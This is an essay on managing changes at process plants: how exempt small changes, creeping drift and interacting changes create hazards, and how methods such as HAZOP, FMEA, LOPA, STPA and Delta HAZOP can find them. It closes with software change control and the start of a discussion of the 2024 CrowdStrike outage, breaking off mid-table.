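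Exceptional rain fell in 2014 while the roof was low in the tank. Water collected faster than the drain could remove it, and the centre of the roof sagged until the base of a valve touched the tank floor. The contact pushed the valve open, petrol flowed through, and the roof sank faster. Better drainage might have reduced the sag, and shorter struts might have kept it from opening the valve. This combination of drainage and struts had been in place for years before the rain.

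AIChE's *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem* describes a similar combination of changes involving a tank of acrylic acid, a liquid that can react with itself and give off heat. Removing a steam trap, a device that drains water from steam pipes, had made the temperature control unreliable. Operators had also turned off the flow that mixed cooler acid from the bottom of the tank into the top. The top layer stayed warm and kept reacting until the reaction went out of control. The tank had no temperature indicator, and the first sign of trouble was vapour from the vent.

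Bypasses, which temporarily switch off an alarm or automatic shutdown, are especially likely to interact. Clarke warns that staff can approve them one by one until several related protections are off at the same time. Hansen and Gammel list bypasses among the usual exemptions, but a checklist they reprint includes them among the temporary changes that need review.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of changes. Thirty changes form 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 / 2). Most will be harmless, since a new gasket in one building seldom affects a pump in another. But if, for illustration, 1 pair in 1,000 were hazardous and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one hazardous pair would be about 35 per cent.

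The 435 pairs among thirty changes can be checked gradually, as each change is assessed. Whoever assesses the thirtieth change needs to compare it with only the 29 earlier ones, and can dismiss most of those quickly. But they need a list of the earlier changes, and exempt changes may appear only in old work orders.

### The moving baseline

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, uses the example of a temperature setting to show how small increases made to raise output can move a process towards unsafe conditions. Operators may compare each new setting with the one they used last week. Because that baseline moves with every increase, the screener sees nothing wrong as the increases accumulate.

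Suppose a site exempts any change of less than 10 per cent from safety review, and staff raise a setting by 2 per cent 30 times. The figures here and in later calculations are invented. Each increase is exempt because it is measured against the previous setting, but together they raise the original setting by 81 per cent (1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.81).

If the screener instead compares every step with the original, reviewed setting, the first four steps bring the total change to 8.2 per cent. The fifth would bring it to 10.4 per cent, so the same limit now stops it.

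The reviewers may then approve the higher setting as the new baseline, but only if they examine the whole 10.4 per cent rise. If they assess only the latest 2 per cent and reset the baseline anyway, the drift starts again from an approved setting that they never fully reviewed. The misleading guidance on calculation methods discovered after San Onofre carried the same risk.

Clarke found that most sites control their alarm settings well but are much less strict about the operating limits meant to protect equipment from long-term damage. An operator can often change those limits from the control panel after only nominally consulting anyone else. Furnace tubes deteriorate much faster at temperatures even slightly above the recommended level, so a small rise can shorten their life without immediately disrupting the process.

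A German waste-recovery plant shows how far a site can depart from its reviewed state. Its combustion unit was permitted to run at 1 megawatt but was running at 3.5. For years the plant had also burnt ten tonnes a day of chemical waste from other companies, which its permit did not allow. The supervisory authority had known about the waste for 14 years, did not consider the modification substantial and required no risk analysis. An explosion in 2014 killed one worker and damaged 40 homes. Investigators never determined its cause, so the case shows that the plant departed from its permit but not whether this contributed to the explosion. The Loss Prevention Bulletin does not report whether the power rose in steps or all at once.

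### Expected hazards among the exempt changes

A very good screener can let through more hazards than a mediocre reviewer because exempt changes are so numerous. Suppose a site makes 1,000 changes a year and exempts 900 of them, and each exempt change has a 1 in 300 chance of introducing a serious hazard. The expected number of hazards is 900 / 300 = 3 a year. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one hazard in a year is 1 − (299/300)⁹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

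The other 100 changes go to review because they look riskier, and 1 in 20 of them carries a hazard. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of these 5 hazards and miss 0.5 on average. Six-sevenths of the hazards that reach the plant therefore come from changes judged too small to review.

The screener has still done well by one measure, because an exempt change is less likely to introduce a hazard (0.33 per cent) than a reviewed change is to still contain one (0.5 per cent). But there are so many more exempt changes that, in total, they can be expected to introduce six times as many hazards as remain in the reviewed ones.

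This result depends on the invented rate. If 1 exempt change in 3,000 were hazardous, the exempt group would introduce 0.3 hazards a year, fewer than the reviewed group. The two groups would contribute equally at a rate of 1 in 1,800. A site that does not know its rate to within a factor of ten cannot tell which group deserves more attention.

The figure of 95 per cent also assumes that the hazards are independent of one another. The printed gaskets had a shared hazard, since the same ink damaged joints all over the plant. Suppose the 900 exempt changes consist of 9 batches of 100 identical parts, and each batch has a 1 in 300 chance of being hazardous throughout. The expected number of hazards is still 3 a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year falls from 95 per cent to about 3 per cent. The site would usually run for decades without trouble and then get 100 hazardous parts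 at once, so its managers could learn very little from a long clean record about whether the exemption was safe.

Interactions and creeping change add to these totals. The 1 in 300 rate covers only the hazards that a change creates by itself. A screener could classify each change correctly and still miss two that are dangerous together.

### Reviewing every change with the same staff

Abolishing the exemption would mean reviewing all 1,000 changes. Full reviews would catch 90 per cent of the 8 hazards and miss only 0.8. But if a full review takes 10 hours of reviewers' time, this would need 10,000 hours a year, compared with 1,000 under the exemption. If the total stayed at 1,000 hours, each change would get one hour instead of 10.

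Reviewers working this way would review the changes containing all 8 hazards, rather than only 5 as under the exemption, but would examine each change less closely. Under the exemption they catch 4.5 hazards. If a one-hour review catches a share *s* of the hazards, they would catch 8*s*, which is less than 4.5 whenever *s* is below about 56 per cent.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *R* be the number of hazards among the changes that already go to review and *E* the number among the exempt ones. Let *L* be the share of hazards that a long review catches and *S* the share that a short one catches. Short reviews of every change catch (*R* + *E*) × *S* hazards, while long reviews of only the non-exempt changes catch *R* × *L*. The short reviews therefore catch fewer hazards when *S*/*L* is less than *R*/(*R* + *E*). In the example, *R*/(*R* + *E*) is 5/8, so a one-hour review has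 to be at least 62.5 per cent as effective as a ten-hour one for reviewing everything to catch at least as many hazards.

Whether it is depends on how quickly reviewers find things. One simple assumption is that every hour uncovers the same fraction of the hazards still hidden. To reach 90 per cent after ten hours, that fraction has to be about 21 per cent, and the blanket policy then does badly:

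| Policy | Hours per review | Share of hazards caught in review | Hazards caught | Hazards that reach the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 100 changes, exempt 900 | 10 | 90% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Review all 1,000, same staff | 1 | 21% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Review all 1,000, ten times the staff hours | 10 | 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 |

On this assumption, even the tenth hour of a full review is worth keeping, because a reviewer finds nearly twice as many hazards in that hour, on average, as they would by spending it on an exempt change.

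The assumption may understate how many hazards a short review catches. Many hazards in small changes are simple once somebody asks the right question, such as whether the new gasket needs a different bolt setting. If a one-hour review caught 70 per cent, reviewing everything would catch 5.6 hazards, more than under the exemption. A site could estimate the figure by having reviewers spend an hour each on past changes whose hazards it already knows.

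Experience in industry mostly supports the pessimistic case. Clarke has seen companies require every change to undergo a hazard and operability study, in which a team questions a design part by part. This created a huge backlog, and small changes then usually went through with no scrutiny at all. Some of his clients had hundreds or even thousands of open change requests, many of which nobody intended to carry out. He gives no accident rates for these sites, so his evidence shows that blanket review fails, but not how much harm follows.

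Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, reports hearing the same complaint in his audits as a process-safety consultant. Staff who need signatures from several departments consider the system bureaucratic and "just want to get the job done". Like Mundy, he worries that people will bypass such a system. Risky changes would then go unreviewed too.

Feltoe wants every change to go through the change procedure, partly so that a record exists. But he also warns that the procedure can become a hazard if it delays safety improvements, and he recommends having a competent person screen changes efficiently. Logging that person's decision on each change takes far less work than a review, and it would provide the list of earlier changes needed to look for interactions.

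### What accident records show

Published estimates of how often poor change review contributes to accidents range from under 1 per cent to 80 per cent. Laughland searched the European Union's database of major accidents from 1979 to 2017 and found that only 4 of 891 reports explicitly mentioned management of change. He did not believe the figure because he had read more than 100 entries and found the quality of the information generally very poor. In all four cases, the site had not used a change procedure.

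Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, sorted 630 accidents from several countries by cause. Most accidents had more than one cause, and 149 of the 1,633 causes (9.1 per cent) were failures in managing change. These failures ranked sixth, behind those in hazard analysis, operating procedures, employee participation, training and equipment maintenance. The paper also describes the figure as 9.1 per cent of accidents, but it is a share of causes. If each of the 149 failures belonged to a different accident, they contributed to 24 per cent of the accidents.

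The 80 per cent figure also appears in Piong and colleagues' paper, which takes it from a 2013 article by Gambetti and others and applies it to large-scale incidents. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's own count. The difference may be partly due to what each group counted as a change failure, since almost any accident at a plant that has run for years will follow a change of some kind.

Change management is less prominent in American studies. Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, examined 79 incidents and did not find change management among the nine leading factors. Their ranking used only the five most common factors at each of three levels of severity, so a factor that came sixth at every level would have scored nothing. Over roughly the same period, the change-management paragraph was among the five parts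 of the process safety rule under which OSHA inspectors most often cited chemical companies.

Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, assigned a main cause to each of 81 US incidents from March 2020 to January 2025. They attributed 22 to the condition of equipment, 19 to human and organisational factors and 11 to operating procedures, which leaves at most 29 for change management and all other causes. Their sources were short summaries of incidents that the CSB had not fully investigated. Such a summary is more likely to mention a corroded pipe than a decision made years earlier that the pipe's new material needed no review.

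None of these counts shows how many failures exemptions caused. Of the 149 failures Piong and colleagues counted, 68 involved requested modifications and 46 followed breakdowns, when staff were often in a hurry to restart. A failure in either group could have happened because someone exempted the change, reviewers examined it badly, or a crew ignored the procedure. More exemptions would increase failures of the first kind, but fewer could overload reviewers and increase the other two.

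Accident counts leave out the changes that did no harm. Without the total number of exempt and reviewed changes, nobody can tell whether screeners are exempting the wrong changes or whether exempt changes cause more accidents only because there are more of them. Suppose an industry has 10 accidents a year after exempt changes and 2 after reviewed ones. If it makes 900,000 exempt changes and 100,000 reviewed ones a year, the accident rate is 1 in 90,000 for exempt changes and 1 in 50,000 for reviewed ones, so an exempt change is less likely to be followed by an accident.

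Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own data. About 75 per cent of their incidents happened during normal operation, but they did not adjust for the time plants spent in each mode, and most plants presumably run normally most of the time. Hansen and Gammel cite United Auto Workers figures that do allow a comparison of risk, because the union knew how many members it had in each group. Skilled trades workers, who rarely do repetitive work, made up about 20 per cent of the members but 40 to 50 per cent of the deaths, so they faced a higher risk than other members.

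A site could obtain the missing number for exempt changes from its maintenance records. Laughland advised one British power station to audit its work orders and tour the plant to check whether staff were following the change procedure. Such an audit could count the exempt changes and test how well people had classified them. It would need to be large, because if 1 exempt change in 300 were hazardous, an auditor who picked 300 at random and judged each correctly would still have a 37 per cent chance of finding no hazard. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the auditor would have to examine about 900, as many exempt changes as the site in the example makes in a year.

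## Hazard-analysis methods for small changes and routine operations

Reviewers of a small change need to find hazards that aren't visible in the changed part itself. Engineers do this with hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system or task could cause harm and for the safeguards that prevent it. They designed most of the methods for whole plants or products, but a small team can also apply one to a single valve.

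The hazard from the oversized solenoid that Feltoe describes is hard for these methods to find because the new part works. Suppose the vessel has a block valve on its inlet and another on its outlet, each used either fully open or fully shut. Compressed air holds each valve open against a spring. In an emergency, the control system cuts the power to a solenoid on each valve, which releases the air and lets the spring shut the valve. A larger solenoid on the outlet valve releases the air faster. With invented timings, the inlet valve takes 8 seconds to shut, and the outlet valve used to take 12 but now takes 5. For 3 seconds, liquid keeps entering the vessel but cannot leave, so the pressure rises.

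The technician sees a valve that opens and shuts correctly. Somebody has to compare its closing speed with the other valve's to find the hazard.

### Questions, guide words and failure modes

In a what-if analysis, a few people who know the equipment look at a drawing and a description of the change and ask questions that begin "what if". For each question, they write down the consequence, the existing safeguards and anything that still needs doing. AIChE's *Understand Process Hazards to Manage Change Safely* lists what-if analysis among the common techniques for reviewing changes.

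The team could expose the solenoid hazard by asking, "What if the valve shuts at a different speed?" But because the old solenoid was faulty, they would probably think first about what happens if the new one fails too. A checklist makes them more likely to ask the right question, but only if someone has already written it down, perhaps after an accident elsewhere.

Feltoe describes a case where a checklist would probably have helped. A plant replaced an old fixed ladder with one that met all the relevant standards. The new rungs were spaced slightly differently, and a projection behind the ladder now lined up with one of them. The first person to climb the ladder hit a foot on the projection and fell. Feltoe knows of one permit system with a ladder checklist that includes a question about projections, which few people would think to ask unprompted.

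A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, relies less on inspiration. The chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024). The team divides the plant into sections called nodes and states what each is meant to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each deviation that makes sense, such as "more pressure", the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

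For a small change, the team can limit the study to the affected node. With the solenoid, that would be the outlet line, and "no flow" is an obvious deviation. The team would note that a closed outlet valve raises the pressure in the vessel and list the emergency system as the safeguard. That entry would look satisfactory but be wrong, because the emergency system now causes the pressure rise.

The guide words "early" and "before" would help, but teams use them mainly for batch processes and other sequences. "Outlet shuts before inlet" describes the hazard exactly. Even with these guide words, the team might miss the hazard if the inlet valve belonged to the neighbouring node, so the study should also cover any parts that have to act together with the changed one.

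Another of Feltoe's cases shows where a HAZOP is strong. At one plant, a control valve was running 95 per cent open after an increase in throughput, so staff altered its internal parts to let more through. Engineers had sized a relief valve downstream to handle the flow if the original control valve failed fully open, but the altered valve could pass more than that. Feltoe thinks a HAZOP should at least have raised the question of whether the relief valve was still large enough, and the HAZOP prompt "more flow" leads almost directly to it.

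At another plant, a crew modified a platform during a shutdown, while a large steam pipe beside it was cold. When the plant started up, the pipe expanded, pressed against the platform and cracked. A platform has no flow or pressure, so a HAZOP team studying only the affected part would have had little to discuss. Feltoe suggests that a broader hazard identification study (HAZID) that considers impacts, or a site visit with somebody who knew how the pipe moved when hot, might have identified the hazard.

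Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the components. The analyst lists each part, the ways it could fail, how each failure would affect the rest of the system and how someone would notice it. For a solenoid, the list might include a burnt-out coil, a stuck plunger and a blocked air vent.

FMEA would suit a related incident that Feltoe reports, in which somebody fitted a solenoid with differently arranged air passages and the protection system stopped working. "Air does not escape when the power is cut" is a natural entry in an FMEA. But the oversized solenoid does the same things as the old one, faster. An analyst would have to count "too fast" as a failure, and would probably do so only after realising that the speed mattered.

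Staff discovered the wrong air passages at the next full test of the protection system. The oversized solenoid might pass the same test, since both block valves would shut. To catch it, the tester would have to time the valves and compare their closing times with the original ones, if anyone had recorded them.

### Tasks, safeguards and control systems

Many employers use a job hazard analysis for routine tasks. A supervisor and the people who do the work break the task into steps, identify what could hurt someone at each step, and agree on precautions. To replace a solenoid, for example, the technician isolates the power and air, removes the old part, fits the new one and tests the valve. The obvious hazards are electric shock, trapped air and a valve that moves unexpectedly.

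All of these hazards arise during the job, but the oversized solenoid becomes dangerous after the technician has left. The analysis could still prevent the mistake if it listed collecting the part from the store as a step. The team might then ask what the technician should do when the store has no identical part, and write an instruction to stop and call an engineer.

Changing what is kept in the store may be a better precaution. In a very corrosive part of one plant, a fitter installed a carbon-steel slip plate (a metal disc that blocks a pipe during maintenance) instead of a stainless one, and it corroded away within two days. Feltoe reports that the plant then removed every carbon-steel slip plate from the store, which protected later crews whether or not they understood corrosion.

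Layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, estimates how often a fault would get past every safeguard and cause an accident. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the initial fault by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pump fault would overpressure the vessel once in 10 years if nothing stopped it. The emergency system fails 1 time in 100, and so does a separate relief valve. Overpressure would then occur 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

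With the new solenoid, the analyst can no longer rely on the emergency system. Removing that system from the calculation raises the frequency a hundredfold, to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. This estimate is still far too low. If the emergency system trips twice a year for any reason, and each trip now overpressures the vessel unless the relief valve opens, the frequency is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years.

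An analyst would reach the second figure only after recognising that the safeguard had become a cause. LOPA does not help much with that, because it takes its accident scenarios from an earlier study such as a HAZOP, but it can help people see that the solenoid matters. Jody Olsen (2021), a process-safety consultant, recommends in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes* that teams list every component of a safeguard by its tag number, from the sensor through any solenoids to the final valve. A planner who searched for the solenoid's tag would then find every scenario that depends on it.

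Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to include accidents in which every component works as intended. The team first names the harm to prevent and draws a diagram of what controls what, including people and software. It then goes through each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- the controller does not give the command when the system needs it;
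- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, the team looks for reasons why each of these could happen and why equipment might carry out a correct command badly. In the solenoid case, the control system still gives the right commands, but the valves carry them out in the wrong order. The team would express the result as a constraint that the outlet must not shut until the inlet has shut. People can check later changes against that constraint, such as a new actuator or an edit to a line of code that delays one of the valves.

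The advantage is clearer with software, because a program can carry out a mistaken instruction perfectly, and a list of broken parts will not include that error. But drawing the diagram takes far longer than replacing a solenoid, so STPA makes sense for a small change mainly when the site already has the diagram. STPA does not give accident frequencies, and it is awkward for finding hazards that don't involve commands, such as the corrosive ink on Feltoe's gaskets.

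| Method | What people need | What they produce | Question that exposes the fast solenoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if with checklist | A description of the change and people who know the equipment | Consequences and actions for each question | What if the valve shuts faster? |
| HAZOP | Current drawings and the purpose of each node | Deviations with causes and safeguards | What if the outlet shuts before the inlet? |
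| FMEA | A parts list and the function of each part | Failures with their effects | Does "too fast" count as a failure here? |
| Job hazard analysis | The steps of the task, ideally from watching it | Precautions for each step | What if the store has no identical part? |
| LOPA | Known scenarios, fault frequencies and failure rates | An estimated accident frequency | Which safeguards include this solenoid? |
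| STPA | A diagram of what controls what | Constraints on the system's behaviour | Does the order of closing matter? |

### Olsen's case for keeping the method

Many companies use a HAZOP for the whole plant and a simpler method for small changes. Olsen argues that they should use the same method for both. The review of a small change can have a smaller team, a shorter meeting and cheaper software, but the team should still work through the same deviations, causes and safeguards. Her main reason is that hazard analysis is meant to find hazards that people cannot already see, so a team that chooses a weaker method because a change looks harmless is assuming what the analysis is supposed to check.

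The second part of a trade-magazine series, Chemical Processing's *Process Safety*, compares the light review of small changes with how companies handle other dangerous work. Companies don't relax the rules for welding or entering a confined space because the job is small, and nobody would accept a promise to check within five years whether the welding had been safe. Yet sites do much the same when they make a change after a light review and leave the proper analysis until the next five-yearly update.

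She also thinks managers overestimate the effort involved. A small review may need only three people, including a trained leader and an operator, for an hour or two, plus about the same time to prepare. The team can mark up a printout of the plant's existing HAZOP tables or use a spreadsheet in the same format. She suggests that companies short of qualified leaders create a second grade of leader who handles only small studies.

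Before any hazard analysis, someone fills in Olsen's screening form, which covers the site and its surroundings, the causes and consequences of known accident scenarios, safeguards, process changes and mechanical changes. Process changes then go to a hazard analysis, and mechanical changes go to a review of whether the equipment will stay sound. If a change is neither, the completed form is the only review, though she expects this to be rare.

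The questions on the form are about physical facts, such as whether a pipe has a different diameter. The first part of Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* series (2023) gives examples of questions to avoid, including whether the change introduces new hazards or raises the risk, because these too assume the answer.

Factual questions on a form can also fail to catch a hazard. An audit of one company's forms found that a well-qualified plant engineer, trained in change management, had missed a change in pipe size. A different pipe size changes the fluid's speed, which can erode the pipe or let solids settle and corrode it. The company added pipe size and fluid velocity to the form and required a process-safety specialist to approve every form. The additions should catch the next change in pipe size, but the need for them shows that the form, like any checklist, can miss hazards it doesn't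 list.

Olsen's best evidence is a near miss with the controls of a gas burner. The change request's title mentioned only replacing or upgrading the programmable controller, and the first screener found no process changes. Another engineer then noticed that the job contained ten changes, seven of which affected the process. A small HAZOP team found that the new program would close a valve completely on shutdown, whereas the old one had left it 6 per cent open. The new valve sealed tightly, so the trapped gas would have no way to bleed off.

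The team rated the hazard as minor, and there was no process or safety reason for the new setting, so they restored the old one. Several other plants had already made the same change after reviews that missed the problem. A technician who had doubted the need for the study helped find the fault and then corrected it at those plants. The first screener had judged the job by its title, so the case supports splitting a job into its individual changes at least as much as it supports the HAZOP.

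Someone filling in Olsen's form would probably catch the solenoid under "safeguards", but the technician thinks he is making a repair and has no reason to fill it in. Olsen describes a similar case in a magazine article for AIChE. Staff replaced obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line and assumed the new ones were replacements in kind because they measured the same range. The bodies had a different pressure rating, and several leaked. She recommends consulting a specialist on such questions, which should take little time if the question is simple.

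### The case for grading reviews by risk

In guidelines that Olsen quotes and criticises, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an arm of AIChE, advises companies to screen for hazards and potential consequences first and then choose a method to match, with more rigorous analysis where the consequences could be severe. For reviews of changes, it suggests that particular techniques may be necessary for complex situations or "those with a higher perceived risk". US law permits this approach. Olsen concedes that OSHA does not require a full process hazard analysis for every change, and that employers may wait until the five-yearly update to include a change in the analysis.

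Grading saves review time for the changes that need it. Olsen's small HAZOP takes about 4 to 8 hours of staff time if only the leader prepares. The site in the earlier example had 1,000 review hours a year and exempted 900 changes. If a third of those changes needed a small HAZOP under her form, they would add 1,200 to 2,400 hours and more than double the workload. She expects companies to recover the time through quicker five-yearly updates, but gives no figures. She also argues that her reviews take longer only where the old ones were inadequate, which rules out any case where a shorter review was good enough.

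Feltoe also objects to a single method because different changes need different kinds of analysis. He lists HAZOP, FMEA, HAZID, what-if questions, job safety analysis and a walk around the site, alone or combined. The platform and solenoid examples support his view. In the solenoid example, a company whose standard HAZOP leaves out the timing words could apply it faithfully to every change and still miss the fast valve. Olsen partly allows for this by sending mechanical changes to a separate review and recommending a different kind of analysis for changes to procedures.

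Olsen seems right that a screener should not grade a change by how risky it looks. But a site can grade changes by something it already knows, such as the severity of the accident the affected equipment protects against. The solenoid looks trivial, but an earlier study will have established that the emergency system it belongs to is important. Feltoe wants sites to identify all the parts of safety-critical systems in their documents and on the equipment itself. A technician who found such a label on the valve could send the job for review without predicting what a larger solenoid would do.

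Changes that carry out a recommendation from an earlier hazard study easily escape both approaches. Olsen often sees this given on forms as the reason for skipping the analysis. But the people who made the recommendation may have discussed it only briefly, and a fix for one hazard can introduce another.

### Finding changes that have accumulated

The five-yearly update of the process hazard analysis is supposed to catch combined effects that reviewers of single changes miss. According to AIChE (2013), the team can either redo the study from the beginning or revise the old one to account for changes, incidents and new information. In a 1998 interpretation, OSHA asked employers to check that modifications since the last study had gone through the change procedure and that the updated study reflected them.

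A team that works from the file of reviewed changes will not find the solenoid in it. Redoing the study is more thorough but may not help either, because the drawing still shows a block valve with a solenoid. Chemical Processing's *Take The Right Steps With Hazard Assessments* makes a similar point about wear. If a subtle change in the equipment makes a shutdown system trip more often, a team repeating a traditional HAZOP would not notice this as a change.

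*HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes an alternative called Delta HAZOP, which ExxonMobil has used at its Fawley site in southern England. The team studies what has changed since the last HAZOP. It reviews change records, operating data, near misses, equipment failures, staffing and how often the safety devices have had to act. It also looks for changes that bypassed the procedure and temporary changes that have stayed in place too long.

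In one study at Fawley, the team noticed frequent high-level alarms on towers whose safety valves release to the open air. Overfilling a similar tower caused the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. An earlier assessment had rated the risk at Fawley as low, partly because operators would respond to the alarm. Since that assessment, the alarm on the worst tower had sounded 14 times, many more than before. Cuts in the steam supply often caused two or three unplanned shutdowns a year, and each one led to a restart, when overfilling is most likely.

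The team also found that the alarm sat within the normal range of the level control, so operators could get used to hearing it. The site had also reduced testing of the alarm from several times a year to once every three or four years. The team concluded that the extra restarts made the frequency about ten times higher than the assessment had assumed, and that it could not count on operators to respond during a restart. Based on these findings, none of which would have appeared on a drawing, it raised the risk to medium.

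Kenny provides one of the few measured comparisons of these methods. At Fawley, the first two Delta HAZOPs produced about half as many comments as expected from a normal HAZOP, but identified more significant risks. They also took less of the team's time but more preparation. Kenny also reports that repeated HAZOPs of the same refinery units found progressively less risk, presumably because staff had already dealt with the worst problems.

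The comparison covers two studies of units similar, but not identical, to those in the normal HAZOPs, and Kenny works for the company that promotes the method. Counts of risks can also mislead, as the alarm problem counted as eight medium risks because the unit had eight similar towers. Much of the benefit may have come from the operating data, which a team could also bring to a normal HAZOP. The earlier HAZOP had already identified the hazards, so the new studies mainly added a better estimate of how serious they had become.

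Delta HAZOP also depends on a good earlier study. Kenny requires at least two previous HAZOPs, and his site alternates between the two methods. The IChemE Safety Centre requires one high-quality HAZOP of the plant in operation and permits several Delta HAZOPs in a row. It rules out the method if the earlier study is a copy of one for a supposedly identical unit, because units stop being identical once people operate them differently.

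If each study looked only for changes since the last one, slow drift could go unnoticed through several studies, just as a screener misses it when comparing each setting only with the previous one. Under the guidance, teams therefore compare operating data with the original design limits and check whether the design assumptions still hold. For the solenoid, they would compare the valve's closing time with the time engineers recorded when they commissioned the plant, because the last test might already have been done with the wrong part installed.

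Some sites hold a workshop to look for creeping change. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) describes trials of this at a gas-fired power station, an onshore gas terminal and an offshore gas storage facility. Managers, engineers, operators and maintenance staff discussed prompts about ageing, equipment, the process and the workforce. A workshop takes about a day, while updating a HAZOP typically takes several days or weeks, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017).

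The workshops found specific equipment faults and a study that had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post. At the terminal, which had recently updated its HAZOP, the team found fewer problems than at the other sites, and those it did find came from changes people had made to solve earlier problems. This fits Olsen's warning about recommendations. Goff and Holroyd do not report how many problems each workshop found, so it is hard to judge how much a workshop adds to a recent HAZOP.

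*Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* (Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version at the energy company E.ON. At one site, operators had moved a heat detector further from a boiler because normal heat kept setting it off. They had followed the manufacturer's advice, which drew on experience at other sites. The workshop team realised that the detector might now miss a fire, and asked for a new fire risk assessment and an independent study of the detector's position.

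E.ON's teams look back five years because they expect staff to remember that far. They ask whether anyone has replaced equipment with a different model, which might lead a technician to mention the solenoid. But they do not discuss changes that went through the change procedure, because they assume reviewers dealt with the risks. The teams could therefore miss an interaction between two changes that reviewers approved separately, although they do ask about concentrations of changes in one system.

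An audit of exempted work doesn't rely on memory, and in the solenoid's case the model numbers would reveal the change. Since a random sample has to be large, it makes sense to start with work on safety-critical equipment. If 60 of the site's 900 exempt changes were of this kind, an auditor could check all 60. That would miss hazards that begin elsewhere, like the platform beside the steam pipe, so the auditor would still need a random sample of the rest.

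### Analysing a range of conditions once

Pilot plants, where engineers test a process on a small scale before building the full version, may get a new feed, catalyst or valve every week. Research laboratories can change even faster. A full analysis for each set-up would take longer than many of the experiments, so a team can analyse a range of conditions once. The team lists the permitted chemicals and equipment, sets limits on quantities, temperature and pressure, and designs safeguards for the worst conditions within those limits. Researchers can then vary the set-up within the range after a short check, and go back to the team if they want to go outside it.

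OSHA's separate standard for laboratories similarly requires each employer to have a written plan that specifies, among other things, which operations need prior approval. Employers choose these operations themselves, so the protection depends on their setting limits that researchers can recognise during an experiment.

Quantity is usually an important limit. If a chemist makes ten times as much product in a larger flask of the same shape, the reaction can give off ten times as much heat, but the surface that loses the heat is only about 4.6 times as large (10^(2/3)). A reaction that stayed cool in the small flask may therefore overheat in the larger one, even with the same recipe.

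The team may miss the worst case if it analyses only the highest value of each condition. Five conditions that can each be high or low give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the most dangerous one may include a low value. In some reactions, cooling the mixture lets unreacted material build up, which then reacts all at once when the mixture warms. The worst case can also lie in the middle of a range. Flammable vapour burns only when its concentration in air is neither too low nor too high, so a team that checked only the two ends might conclude that the whole range was safe.

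The same approach would work for the solenoid on a pilot plant that changes its valves often. The team could require the inlet valve to shut within 8 seconds and the outlet valve to take at least 10. A technician could then fit any solenoid from an approved list and time both valves before the next run. An outlet valve that shut in 5 seconds would fail the test, and the technician would not need to know the reason for the limit. The test would not show whether the solenoid's seals could withstand the chemicals around it, so the team would have to consider materials when it drew up the list.

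## Software updates that bypass full testing

Software teams also approve some kinds of work once and then repeat them without another review, much as the pilot-plant team approves a list of solenoids. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, calls this a standard change. Somebody writes a procedure for a common, low-risk job, such as adding memory to a server, and the people who authorise changes assess its risks in full. Staff can then follow the procedure without a new assessment unless the procedure changes. ITIL also has normal changes, which need authorisation each time, and emergency changes, which get a faster decision.

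A standard change is safe to exempt if its procedure determines everything that matters. Restarting a web server, for example, is much the same each time. But if the procedure is "publish the latest set of rules", the steps stay the same while the rules change. The original assessment cannot have covered rules written later. The security company CrowdStrike was following a long-established routine of this kind when it published rules that crashed millions of computers on 19 July 2024.

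### Code, configuration, data and content

Many teams decide how thoroughly to test an update partly by whether it changes code, configuration, data or content. Code is the program's instructions. Configuration is the settings the program reads, such as how long to wait for a reply. Data is the records it works on, such as a price list, and content is material like help pages or descriptions of known attacks. These categories overlap. CrowdStrike, for example, described its faulty update as a "content configuration update".

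There are good reasons to treat code more strictly than settings and content. Editing code can break any part of a program, while changing a setting only selects among things the program can already do, so in theory testing the program once covers every later choice. Changes to settings and content are also often urgent, as when a bank wants to block a new type of fraud the same day.

Testers try only some of the choices a user can make. Suppose an online shop's program divides the weight of an order by the number of boxes, and the testers try one, two and three boxes. Years later, a clerk adds a downloadable product and enters zero boxes. The program divides by zero and the checkout fails, even though the code hasn't changed since it passed the tests. A programmer who corrects the spelling of an error message, however, has changed the code and may wait days for tests that are unlikely to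 find a problem.

The type of an update shows which file changed, but its possible effect depends on which instructions will run as a result, how many machines will run them, and what those machines control. Exempting updates from full testing by type therefore has the same weakness as the exemption for replacement in kind.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see what other programs are doing and is harder for attackers to disable. But an error there stops the whole machine, while an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

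The company updated Falcon in two ways. Sensor releases contained the code, together with the machine-learning models. Rapid Response Content contained descriptions of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives show how differently the company treated them before the outage:

| | Sensor releases | Rapid Response Content |
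|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Occasional | 10 to 12 updates a day |
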